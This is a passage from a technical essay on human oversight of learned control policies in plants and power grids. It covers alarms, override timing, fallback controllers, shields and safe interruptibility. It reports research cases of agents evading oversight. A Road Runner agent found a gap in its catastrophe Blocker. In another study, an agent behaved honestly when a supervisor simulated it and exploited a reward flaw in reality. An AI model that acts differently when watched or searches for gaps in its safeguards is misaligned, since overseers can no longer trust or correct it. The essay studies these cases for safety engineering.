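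Woods and colleagues also mark critical moments, when a mistake would greatly reduce the reward. They run a simulation from a given moment and record the total reward, then repeat it with the policy's next $n$ actions replaced by random ones. The average loss of reward is the criticality of that moment for $n$ mistakes. The safety margin is the number of mistakes the policy can make before the loss is likely to exceed a limit the user sets.

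Running all those simulations during operation would take too long, so the designer runs them beforehand and pairs each result with an estimate that is quick to compute. This estimate is the agent's predicted reward under its policy minus its predicted reward after the worst single wrong step. The pairs form a table, and during operation the software computes only the estimate and looks up the margin.

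In Beamrider, a person who examined only the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins, and always chose correctly, could potentially prevent 47 per cent of the agent's losses. On the column, 5 per cent of the 480 decisions in a shift would be 24, few enough that an operator might consider each one. However, the margins are based on random mistakes, whereas a policy misled by a fouled heater would make the same mistake every minute. The margins also count only losses that the reward includes.

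Researchers know much more about how to produce explanations than about whether they help people predict a policy or catch its errors. Woods and colleagues give worked examples but tested no users, and they call much of the work exploratory. The evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a controlled study in which experts using a decision aid with visual explanations were about 5 to 8 per cent more accurate than those using an unexplained one. It also cites an experiment in which people relied too heavily on advice merely because it was labelled as coming from AI, even when their own judgement was correct. Neither result concerns someone supervising a control policy for hours. Mussi and colleagues think simple explanations often amount to a request for blind trust, and would rather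 let operators explore the system's behaviour themselves. A deployer can test whether explanations help at its own plant by comparing how many bad actions operators spot with and without them.

### An alarm with a limited budget

An operator who is looking elsewhere will miss even a good display, so the software must sometimes call for attention. If it calls too often, the operator starts to ignore it. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built a competition around this trade-off. It drew 100 participants, and its organisers included RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid.

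Each entrant supplied an agent to run a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines, rearrange connections within substations, or pay power stations to change their output. A simulated opponent cut one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, it disconnected itself and its load shifted to other lines. The scenario ended in failure as soon as some consumers lost power.

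The agent could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. An attention budget limited these alarms. With $\alpha_t$ as the budget at step $t$ and 288 steps in a day,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each alarm uses 1 unit of the agent's budget, a quiet day restores 1.5 units, and the budget never exceeds 3. An agent with less than 1 unit cannot send an alarm. Starting from a full budget, an agent could send three alarms within a quarter of an hour, but would then have to wait 16 hours to send a fourth.

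This is a crude model of attention. Marot and colleagues argue that a relevant warning builds trust and an irrelevant one damages it, yet the model deducts the same amount of attention for both. It also assumes that the operator's attention recovers at the same rate at three in the morning as at noon.

### Scoring a warning

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal. An agent that got through the week scored 100 for its alarms, however many it had sent. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and naming the wrong area cut a valid alarm's score to about two thirds. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70.

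The formula printed in the paper is linear. An alarm for the right area earns $100(1 - d/25)$ points, where $d$ is the difference in minutes between its lead time and the ideal 35. But the scores published in the same paper fit a squared version, $100(1 - (d/25)^2)$, which deducts less for small errors. An alarm sent 20 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal, so it earns 40 points under the printed formula and 64 under the squared one, or 42.7 under the squared one if the alarm names the wrong area.

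| Minutes before failure | Printed formula, right area | Squared formula, right area | Squared formula, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 84 | 56 |
| 40 | 80 | 96 | 64 |
| 35 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 64 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 20 | 36 | 24 |

The two best agents' valid alarms scored 100, 66.7, 64 (twice), 56 (twice), 42.7 (twice) and 24. Given the alarms' published times, all these scores fit the squared formula. Slides by Marot (2022) give one of the 42.7 scores as 43, which also fits. The linear formula would have given about 27 for that alarm.

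### What the best agents managed

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly gave a valid warning in 5 of its 8 failures and SupremaciaChina in 4 of its 8. Both drew on actions that an earlier winning agent had learned, but neither was purely a reinforcement-learned policy. Xd_silly used a neural network to search sequences of up to four actions and checked the best in simulation, while SupremaciaChina relied more on rules.

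The difference in planning affected when they raised alarms. Xd_silly raised one only when it could find no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. SupremaciaChina raised alarms more readily in response to overloads, guided partly by a learned model of when an alarm was appropriate. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, compared with Xd_silly's 0.63. It had too little budget to send another 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd_silly.

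In one January scenario, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before it failed and had no budget left for a better-timed one. Xd_silly survived that episode and failed 19 steps before the end of the week, but it had enough budget left to warn 20 minutes ahead. In two other scenarios, both agents' last alarms came close to the ideal time, but this was partly luck, because they had run out of budget and would probably have sent more alarms with a larger one.

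The agents were poor at locating the trouble. Under the squared formula, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area, and picking one of the three areas at random would have done better on average. Nine alarms is a small sample, but an operator sent to the wrong part of the grid loses some of the 35 minutes the warning was meant to provide.

In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent did send an alarm, but only ten minutes before the collapse, just too late to count. These failures often came straight after the opponent had cut an important high-voltage line. An agent could not have known 35 minutes earlier which line the opponent would cut, so it could only have warned that the grid would not survive losing that line.

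The scoring also left out most false alarms. Xd_silly's rate implies roughly 80 alarms over the about 130 days it kept the grid running, and only 5 of its failures had a valid alarm. Some of the other alarms may have marked real difficulties that the agent then resolved. An operator would still have stopped other work for each of them, but the agent lost no points for them in scenarios it completed.

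No human operator took part in the competition, so nobody received the alarms or could take over to prevent the blackout. The competition measured whether a warning came at a time the organisers thought useful. They assumed but did not test that an operator could understand the problem and fix it in 35 minutes.

### Why a capable policy is harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own, one that did nothing and an expert agent that used intensive simulation to choose corrective actions. They ran both on another 24 scenarios, this time a month long. Both agents eventually failed in every scenario, so the number of successful warnings can be compared directly.

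The simpler rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of the passive agent's 24 failures, but in only 10 of the expert agent's. The improved rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might cut, and sent an alarm if the predicted overload was high enough and there had been no recent alarm. This raised the number of successful warnings to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the expert.

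When the agent is passive, an overload on a weakened grid almost always leads to failure because nothing relieves it, so an alarm rule can predict the failure from the state of the grid alone. A capable agent relieves many of those overloads, so the same rule often raises false alarms and uses up budget that the agent will need later. The remaining failures are the ones the agent could not prevent, and their causes are more complicated. To predict them, the alarm has to model the agent's actions as well as the grid.

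The same thing would happen on the column. A high-level alarm predicts flooding well if nothing moves the drain valve. But if the policy corrects nine high levels out of ten, the alarm is wrong nine times out of ten, and the operator learns to ignore it before the one time it is right. The deployer therefore has to check the alarms again whenever the policy improves.

### What AI4REALNET had added by 2026

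Marot and colleagues suggested that a learned alarm might do better than rules. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna (2024) trained such models on about 40,000 data points from the failures of three grid agents. The best model predicted failures with 82 per cent accuracy and distinguished survival from failure in 87 per cent of cases. According to Hassouna's *failure_prediction*, the data distinguish survival from failure one, three or five steps ahead. At five minutes a step, this gives 5, 15 or 25 minutes of warning, and the shortest would have been too late for the competition.

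A model that is 87 per cent accurate can still overwhelm an operator with false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the model is right 87 per cent of the time about both safe and dangerous states, and one state in 1,000 precedes a failure. Over 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, it would raise about 130 false alarms. The competition's attention budget would recover about 5 units in that time. With a stricter threshold, the model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

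This work became part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. RTE and TenneT are partners. The project's interface, InteractiveAI, grew out of an earlier collaboration between the French research institute IRT SystemX and companies including RTE, the railway SNCF and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, described in the institute's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). Bessa writes in *AINETUS* that InteractiveAI gives the operator a live, zoomable view of the network, a history of events, notifications of risks, and suggestions to adopt or ignore. The accompanying alarm functions predict the agent's failures, estimate uncertainty and provide a dashboard of explanations. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report to the European Commission, also lists visual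 "what-if" tools and protocols for testing all this with people.

The failure forecaster in AINETUS, the project's open-source software for grids, comes closest to the alarm that the competition lacked. For each of several critical lines, it forecasts demand and generation an hour ahead, simulates the loss of the line, and estimates whether the agent would fail. It can therefore warn of a weakness before anything has broken. Its inputs include the measure of unfamiliarity described earlier and the uncertainty of the forecast. In live tests, the software raises an alert only if simulating an immediate disconnection also produces a failure. In a sample run, the rule for one line produced alerts 60 and 40 minutes before the agent failed at step 259, but the rules for two other lines produced none. The documentation does not report the forecaster's overall accuracy.

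Language models turn the forecaster's predictions into short rules, and a program translates the rules into English for the operator. The translation needs checking. In one AINETUS example, the rule predicts failure when unfamiliarity is at least 0.79, but the English sentence gives the condition as 0.79 or less. This may be only a slip in the documentation, but in a control room the same error would reassure operators in the unfamiliar conditions that the rule was meant to flag.

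AI4REALNET also lists a module that estimates an operator's cognitive performance and stress from physiological data. The estimate could in principle replace the competition's fixed budget, and the software would then hold back minor alarms when the operator was already under strain. The module would need careful validation, since a wrong estimate could suppress an important alarm.

These components have become easier to obtain but are still some way from routine use. In *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, Jones (2026) reported in June that grid operators everywhere could now use AINETUS. Jones also described a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when poor data rule out full autonomy. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, puts it at the "sandbox" stage on its *AINETUS* page and lists "smart alarm management" among future uses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues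 found that operators still lacked the measures of uncertainty and reliability they would need to judge how far to trust GridOptions, TenneT's tool for comparing switching plans.

The project's 2026 competition dropped the alarm score. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* that 80 per cent of the score depended on operating cost and 20 per cent on the use of renewable energy. Their controller, which uses optimisation and simulation with no learned decision rule, completed 189 of 208 scenarios. It did so partly by keeping selected lines disconnected, because the rules barred the simulated opponent from starting an attack in a region where one of its target lines was already out. Warning the operator in the other 19 scenarios would not have raised the controller's score.

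## Building an override that works in time

A warning helps only if the operator can change what the plant does in time to prevent harm. On the hypothetical distillation column, the operator does this by pressing a button that switches control to the fallback controller. Several steps come between the button press and the valves moving, and each takes time and can fail.

### From the button to the valves

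The button sends a signal to the plant's control system, which checks that the person pressing it is authorized. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, mention a digitally signed message as one form the signal could take, since designers want to let people interrupt a machine in specified ways without letting anyone do it at any time. If a site rule also requires a manager's signature, the manager's response time adds to the time the override takes.

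A switch then disconnects the policy from the valves and connects the fallback controller, which sends its own valve positions. When the trouble is over, someone returns control to the policy. The switch should run outside the policy's software so that a crashed policy can't block it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) says that the oversight measures in the EU AI Act include limits that a high-risk system cannot override. It identifies ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, as the one that deals with transfer of control.

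HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the action as parts of one safety function. An override test that ends when the screen shows "fallback" therefore doesn't check the steam valve, which may be stuck.

### The time condition

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the operator's part into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The plant then needs time to respond. An override works only if

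$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{plant}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the alarm to the harm. For a first estimate, Akintoye and Harrow divide the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the speed at which the reading is changing.

Suppose the invented column's pressure alarm sounds at 2 bar and its relief valve opens at 5 bar. The pressure can keep rising for up to 5 minutes after the fallback controller cuts the steam. In a slow fault, dirt builds up in the condenser that cools the vapour leaving the top of the column, and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute. In a fast fault, the cooling-water pump stops and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute.

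| Minutes | Dirty condenser | Stopped pump |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Understand the cause | 7 | 7 |
| Decide | 3 | 3 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Plant responds | 5 | 5 |
| Total needed | 18 | 18 |
| Available | 30 | 6 |
| Margin | +12 | −12 |

In the stopped-pump case, the plant's own response takes 5 of the 6 minutes, which leaves one minute for all four human steps. Those steps take 13 minutes, and training cannot shorten them to one. Setting the alarm at 1.5 bar would add a minute but cause more false alarms. The human times here are invented, so a deployer has to measure real ones with its own operators.

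Operators can also have too little time on real columns. Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. Its xylene column normally ran at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, with an alarm at 0.9 and a design limit of 5.3. They simulated three faults: a blocked vapour outlet, which raises the pressure; a failed level sensor, which lets the base of the column drain; and a loss of refrigerant, which overheats a compressor. The usual guidance for safety alarms gives operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. All three faults left far less, so they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard against any of them. They used a dynamic simulation because the simple division assumes a constant rate, and a pressure rise that accelerates reaches the limit sooner.

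Estimates of the time available for an override also depend on when they start counting. *Process Safety Time*, a definition published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, counts from the failure itself, whereas Akintoye and Harrow's estimate counts from the alarm. A learned policy can cause a long delay between the two. If the column's drain slowly clogs, the policy keeps opening the drain valve further and the level stays normal. The alarm sounds only after the valve is fully open and the policy can no longer compensate. A display of how much travel each valve has left would warn the operator earlier than the level does.

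Equipment also slows down over time. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden gives temperature probes and valves in fouling service as examples, and advises choosing a response time that will still be short enough at the end of the equipment's working life. If the column's response time grew from 5 minutes to 7, even an instant override would come too late for the stopped pump.

The nuclear industry makes similar calculations. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that compares the time available with the delay before the first cue, the time for diagnosis and response, and the time to carry out the action. *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, a standard listed by GlobalSpec, uses time requirements to determine whether a safety action can be left to an operator or must be automatic. The invented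 column's deployer faces the same choice, and the response to the stopped pump must be automatic.

### Why "off" is also an action

The designer has to choose what the equipment does when the policy is disconnected, and no choice is safe in every state. If the valves on a column stay where they are, steam keeps heating a column that may already be too hot. If the steam valve shuts, vapour stops rising, the liquid it was holding up on the trays falls to the base, and the level there jumps. If the drain valve also shuts, the column fills. A drone whose motors stop will fall, and a car that brakes to a halt may do so in a traffic lane.

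A fallback controller therefore needs to bring the plant to safety from any state in which it might take over, but it doesn't have to match the policy's performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says more generally that a backup controller can do much less than the advanced controller, provided that engineers have verified that the backup is safe.

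Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, use two learned policies to control a pole hanging from a moving cart. One swings the pole up and the other keeps it balanced, but the balancing policy can succeed only from a limited set of positions and speeds around upright, called its region of attraction. In all their experiments, the swing-up policy got the pole into that region before the handover. After a hard knock, the balancing policy could no longer balance the pole, and the swing-up policy had to take over again.

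For the column, the region depends on the speed of the pressure rise as well as on the pressure itself. If $p$ is the pressure in bar and $r$ its rise in bar per minute, the fallback controller can keep the relief valve shut when

$$p + 5r < 5$$

assuming that the rise does not speed up after the handover. At 3 bar and 0.3 bar a minute, the pressure peaks at 4.5 at most. At 3 bar and 0.5 bar a minute it could reach 5.5, so the override would come too late, although a pressure gauge would show the same 3 bar in both cases.

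Learned policies make it harder to guarantee that an override will work in time. Engineers usually tune a fallback controller for normal operation, but a policy with no pressure term in its reward may keep the pressure just below the relief valve's limit. Testing the override only during normal operation would miss this problem. The designer can simulate the fallback controller starting from the most extreme states the policy visits, then either improve the controller or block the policy from entering states from which the controller fails.

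### Handing control back

A clumsy change of controller can itself cause a disturbance. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a simulated humanoid with no human supervisor moved stacked boxes between three towers by walking, lifting, carrying and placing. Three of the designs tested changed the low-level controller whenever the robot moved from one skill to the next. In the one examined closely, the change suddenly gave the joints different targets, and the jolt disturbed the box the robot was holding.

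Kim and colleagues then blended the old controller's output into the new one's over ten steps and changed nothing else. On the same 100 tasks, the three designs' success rates rose from 21 to 32 per cent, from 19 to 32 and from 16 to 38. A design that kept one low-level controller throughout reached 47 per cent, so the abrupt changes explain only part of the difference.

Plant engineers call a switch between control modes without a jolt "bumpless transfer". A PID fallback controller adds up past errors, and if it keeps adding while disconnected, it may cause a huge valve movement as soon as it is connected. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) avoids such jumps by having each controller compute a change to the present signal instead of a new value. In its experiment, control passed smoothly from manual to one automatic controller, then to another and back, even while the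 process was still settling.

Blending is better suited to handing back control than to an emergency. Ten steps on the column would take ten minutes, which is too long when the pump has stopped. An emergency override should act at once, even if it causes a jolt. Blending can be used when the operator hands back control, because the operator can choose a calm moment to do so.

Handing control back to the policy is also difficult because its inputs include the last few valve positions. After an override, these come from the fallback controller, in combinations that may never have occurred in training. Before handing back, the operator should be able to see what the policy would do now. If the steam valve is at 47 per cent and the policy would move it to 48, the change will be gentle. If the policy would move it to 80, the operator should wait or find out why.

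The original fault may also still be there. If control returned to the policy as soon as the pressure fell below the point that triggered the switch, the policy could push the pressure back up within minutes and trigger the switch again. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning control, for instance taking control from the policy at 3 bar and returning it only after the pressure has stayed below 2 bar for ten minutes.

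### When people are too slow

Sharma and Pursiainen reserve full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds or stopping a cascade of electrical failures. Even then, they require the design to include safety limits and fallback mechanisms. Two kinds of automatic safeguard can serve as the override. A shield leaves the policy in control, while Simplex hands control to a backup controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Simplex as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple one that engineers can verify.

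On the column, a Simplex switch would work like this once a minute:

1. The policy proposes valve positions.
2. A monitor predicts the pressure and its rate of rise one minute later.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still recover from there.
4. If it could, the proposal goes to the valves. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

If the column starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and the policy may act only when the next state is also recoverable, the column stays recoverable as long as the predictions are right. With the stopped pump, the pressure at the alarm is 2 bar and rising by 0.5 bar a minute. A minute later it would be 2.5 bar, and even with the fallback running it could reach $2.5 + 5 \times 0.5 = 5$ bar, which is the limit. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback at the alarm, when the pressure would peak at 4.5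 bar at most. The operator in the table would press the button 13 minutes later.

A timely override requires knowing the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several ways of finding it. Engineers can work out a formula beforehand, like the one for the column. Such a formula is quick to check, but a cautious one may trigger the switch too early. Alternatively, the software can check during operation whether a proposed series of commands is safe, and use a stored safe series if the check doesn't finish in time. Switching too early too often creates extra work for the operator, who must manage a handback after each unnecessary fallback.

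### A shielded power grid

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on simulated grids. At each step the policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead to predict the loading of the most heavily loaded line, where 1 is the thermal limit. If the prediction exceeds a threshold of 0.98, the shield vetoes the action. In the paper's equations, the shield then selects the safe action closest to the original, but according to the implementation notes, the software replaced a vetoed action with doing nothing.

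In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service on a small grid and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. In one two-layer design, a policy chose from a short list of switching actions and a lower layer checked them. Malik also ran several designs on a much larger grid that none of them had trained on.

| Test | Design | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
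| Small grid, line lost | No shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line lost | Shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line lost | Two layers and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | No shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two layers, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two layers and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line was lost, the shield tripled the time the grid kept running. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, well over the limit that Malik says the shield always enforces, probably because doing nothing cannot relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. A shield can keep a system safe only if a safe action exists and the shield can find it. A shield that looks only one step ahead may also miss an overload that takes several steps to build up.

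The two-layer design did best, but its shield intervened only once in every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy and its shorter list of actions. Malik did not report how the two-layer design performed without a shield in the outage test, which would have confirmed this or ruled it out. On the large grid, every design survived to the end and the plain policy did about as well as the best one, so that test provides little evidence of what shields add in an emergency.

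A shield also depends on accurate readings. If the column's level sensor sticks at a normal value, a shield that uses it will allow every action while the column fills. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that copies of the same controller can share a fault, which is the reason for pairing different kinds of controller. The same reasoning favours giving the shield its own sensor.

### What remains for the operator

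With an automatic safeguard in place, the operator no longer has to cut the steam in time when the pump stops. The fallback controller has already done so by the time the operator reads the alarm. The operator then finds out what failed, decides whether the column can keep running on the fallback controller, sends someone to the pump, and chooses when to hand back control. These tasks take minutes or hours and depend on knowledge the software lacks.

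The operator can still use the override for slow faults and for dangers the shield has no limit for, such as a contractor working under the relief valve. The designer has to decide whether the shield checks the operator's actions too. If it does, a faulty shield can block the right response, and if it doesn't, a tired operator can make a mistake the shield would have stopped. One answer is to let the operator bypass the shield through a separate, deliberate step that the log records.

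The number of vetoes is worth tracking over weeks. In Malik's outage test, the shield rejected about one action in seven. According to the paper, this suggests that the policy and the limits are poorly matched. On the column, a rise from one veto a week to ten a day would be a good reason to take the policy out of service before anything went wrong. A low count is less informative, because a shield with a stuck sensor also vetoes nothing.

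### Teaching software to do the blocking

Someone has to define what a shield treats as unsafe. Where engineers can't write the limits down, software might learn them by watching a person intervene. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early test of this idea, used three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while a reinforcement-learning agent began to play. Whenever the agent chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty.

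The software stored each situation and action with a label for whether the person had blocked it. A neural network, the Blocker, learned from these labels to make the same decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to err on the side of blocking too much.

In Pong, the catastrophe was the agent moving its paddle too near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

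An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points came more easily than on the second, and the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. This scene was unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A policy that is still learning will, in effect, search for gaps in its shield whenever a gap leads to more reward.

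Penalties without blocking did not work either. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were free to cause them never stopped causing them completely, because continued learning kept erasing what they had learned about the danger. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

The labour involved limits the method more than the failures do. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

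$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic attempts the Blocker needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that careful would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

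A plant would be even harder to oversee, because nobody can slow down a distillation column to give the supervisor time to think. The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, whereas with the stopped pump the supervisor must intervene at least five minutes before the relief valve opens.

### How overrides change what a policy learns

If the policy keeps learning while people override it, it also learns from the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go outside.

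Their first remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own actions instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether the bias then disappears depends on the learning algorithm. Two classic ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move it towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

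Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $s'$ the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if somebody prevented that action, whereas Sarsa uses the action that followed, even if it was an override.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the column hard earns −2 now. The best next action is then worth −10, but half the time the operator cuts the steam instead, which is worth −30. Running gently is worth −15. With $\gamma = 0.95$, Q-learning values running hard at $-2 + 0.95 \times (-10) = -11.5$ and ranks it above running gently. Sarsa averages the values of the two next actions, so it values running hard at $-2 + 0.95 \times (-20) = -21$ and ranks it below running gently.

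Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, under certain conditions, ends up with the policy it would have learned without interruptions, and that Sarsa may not. They also give a variant, Safe Sarsa, whose target uses the action the policy would have chosen. The proofs require a finite number of states and enough uninterrupted practice to try every action again and again. They leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, including the PPO algorithm used for Malik's policies, can have the same property.

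Ignoring overrides is right only if the reward is right, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is. In their example, rain is irrelevant to the value of carrying boxes. But if the column's operator cut the steam because the pressure was too high, and the reward has no term for pressure, then the override was the only sign in the data of the danger. Q-learning would still assign a high value to running the column hard. The designer should use the override to correct the reward or add a limit, rather than rely on an algorithm that either learns to resist the operator or learns nothing from the override.

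*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. In its small test environment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated it and aborted the task if it exploited the flaw in the simulation. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervised task. An evolutionary method, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward, behaved honestly in the supervisor's simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 training runs.

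Langlois and Everitt regard the agent that kept getting caught as arguably the best of these, because it exposes the flawed reward. But an algorithm that ignores every difference between the action it chose and the action carried out will also ignore a sticking valve. The environments were tiny, and a large neural network may not behave as predictably.

A deployer can avoid the problem during operation by freezing the policy's weights, but the problem returns if the designer later retrains the policy on records from the plant.

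### Corrections as training data

Robot designers now deliberately collect human interventions as training data. A policy trained only on demonstrations may have no good response once a small error puts it in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard solution to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert gives the right action for situations that arose while the learner was in control. Often the supervisor takes over after a mistake, and the recorded takeover is used to train the policy to recover. RECAP, a 2026 system from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from both these corrections and the robot's own experience at work.

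Luo and colleagues report that adding experience from robots working on their own to the training data often brings modest gains that level off and can even reverse. They also warn that misjudging whether an attempt succeeded can strengthen the wrong behaviour. Corrections from a control room have a further bias, because they cover only the errors that an operator noticed. If the column's operators always step in late, a policy trained on their overrides will learn to recover late. As the policy improves, overrides become rarer, so the designer has fewer corrections to learn from and the operators get less practice.

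### Recording who acted and why

None of this is possible if the plant records only valve positions. If a steam valve closed at 02:23, the command could have come from the policy, the shield, the fallback controller or the operator, and each source would have different implications for retraining. The log must include the action the policy proposed, the action the valve received, the policy version, the source of the command and the reason for any change of control.

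For the dirty condenser, the invented column's log might read as follows.

| Time | In control | Policy's proposed steam valve position | Actual position | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Policy | 62% | 62% | Pressure alarm at 2 bar |
| 02:23 | Fallback | 63% | 40% | Operator override, reason given: weak cooling |
| 02:28 | Fallback | 63% | 35% | Pressure stops rising |
| 03:40 | Policy | 48% | 47% | Operator hands back, condenser cleaned |

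The deployer can see from this record that the human steps took 13 minutes and the plant's response took 5, and can replace the guesses in the time condition with these measurements. The designer can see that the policy would have opened the steam valve slightly further at 3.3 bar, which points to the missing pressure term in its reward. Investigators would want the same record after an accident.

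Operators will not write a long explanation during an upset, so the screen can offer a few common reasons and let them add a note later. All the equipment should also share one clock. On a column where the policy acts once a minute, a two-minute difference between the clocks on the policy's computer and the control system could make an override appear to come before the alarm that prompted it.

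## Testing whether operators can do the job

The log of the dirty condenser shows that one operator took 13 minutes to override the policy on one night. Another operator might have taken 30 minutes, or slept through the alarm. A deployer that relies on the override needs to know how often its operators will miss a fault, how often they will interrupt a healthy policy, and how long they take. One event can't show that, so the deployer has to test its operators.

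### Four conditions and how to observe them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's oversight is effective only if the person meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A person lacks it if the stop button is broken or their workplace ignores what they say. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. The paper gives the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests suitable weight.

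In their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough, so a deployer has to decide that for its own plant. It can check for each condition separately.

| Condition | What a tester could observe on the hypothetical column |
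|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the steam valve moves and the pressure stays below the limit after the operator presses the button |
| Epistemic access | Whether the operator can say, with the screen suddenly blank, what the pressure was doing and what the policy would do next |
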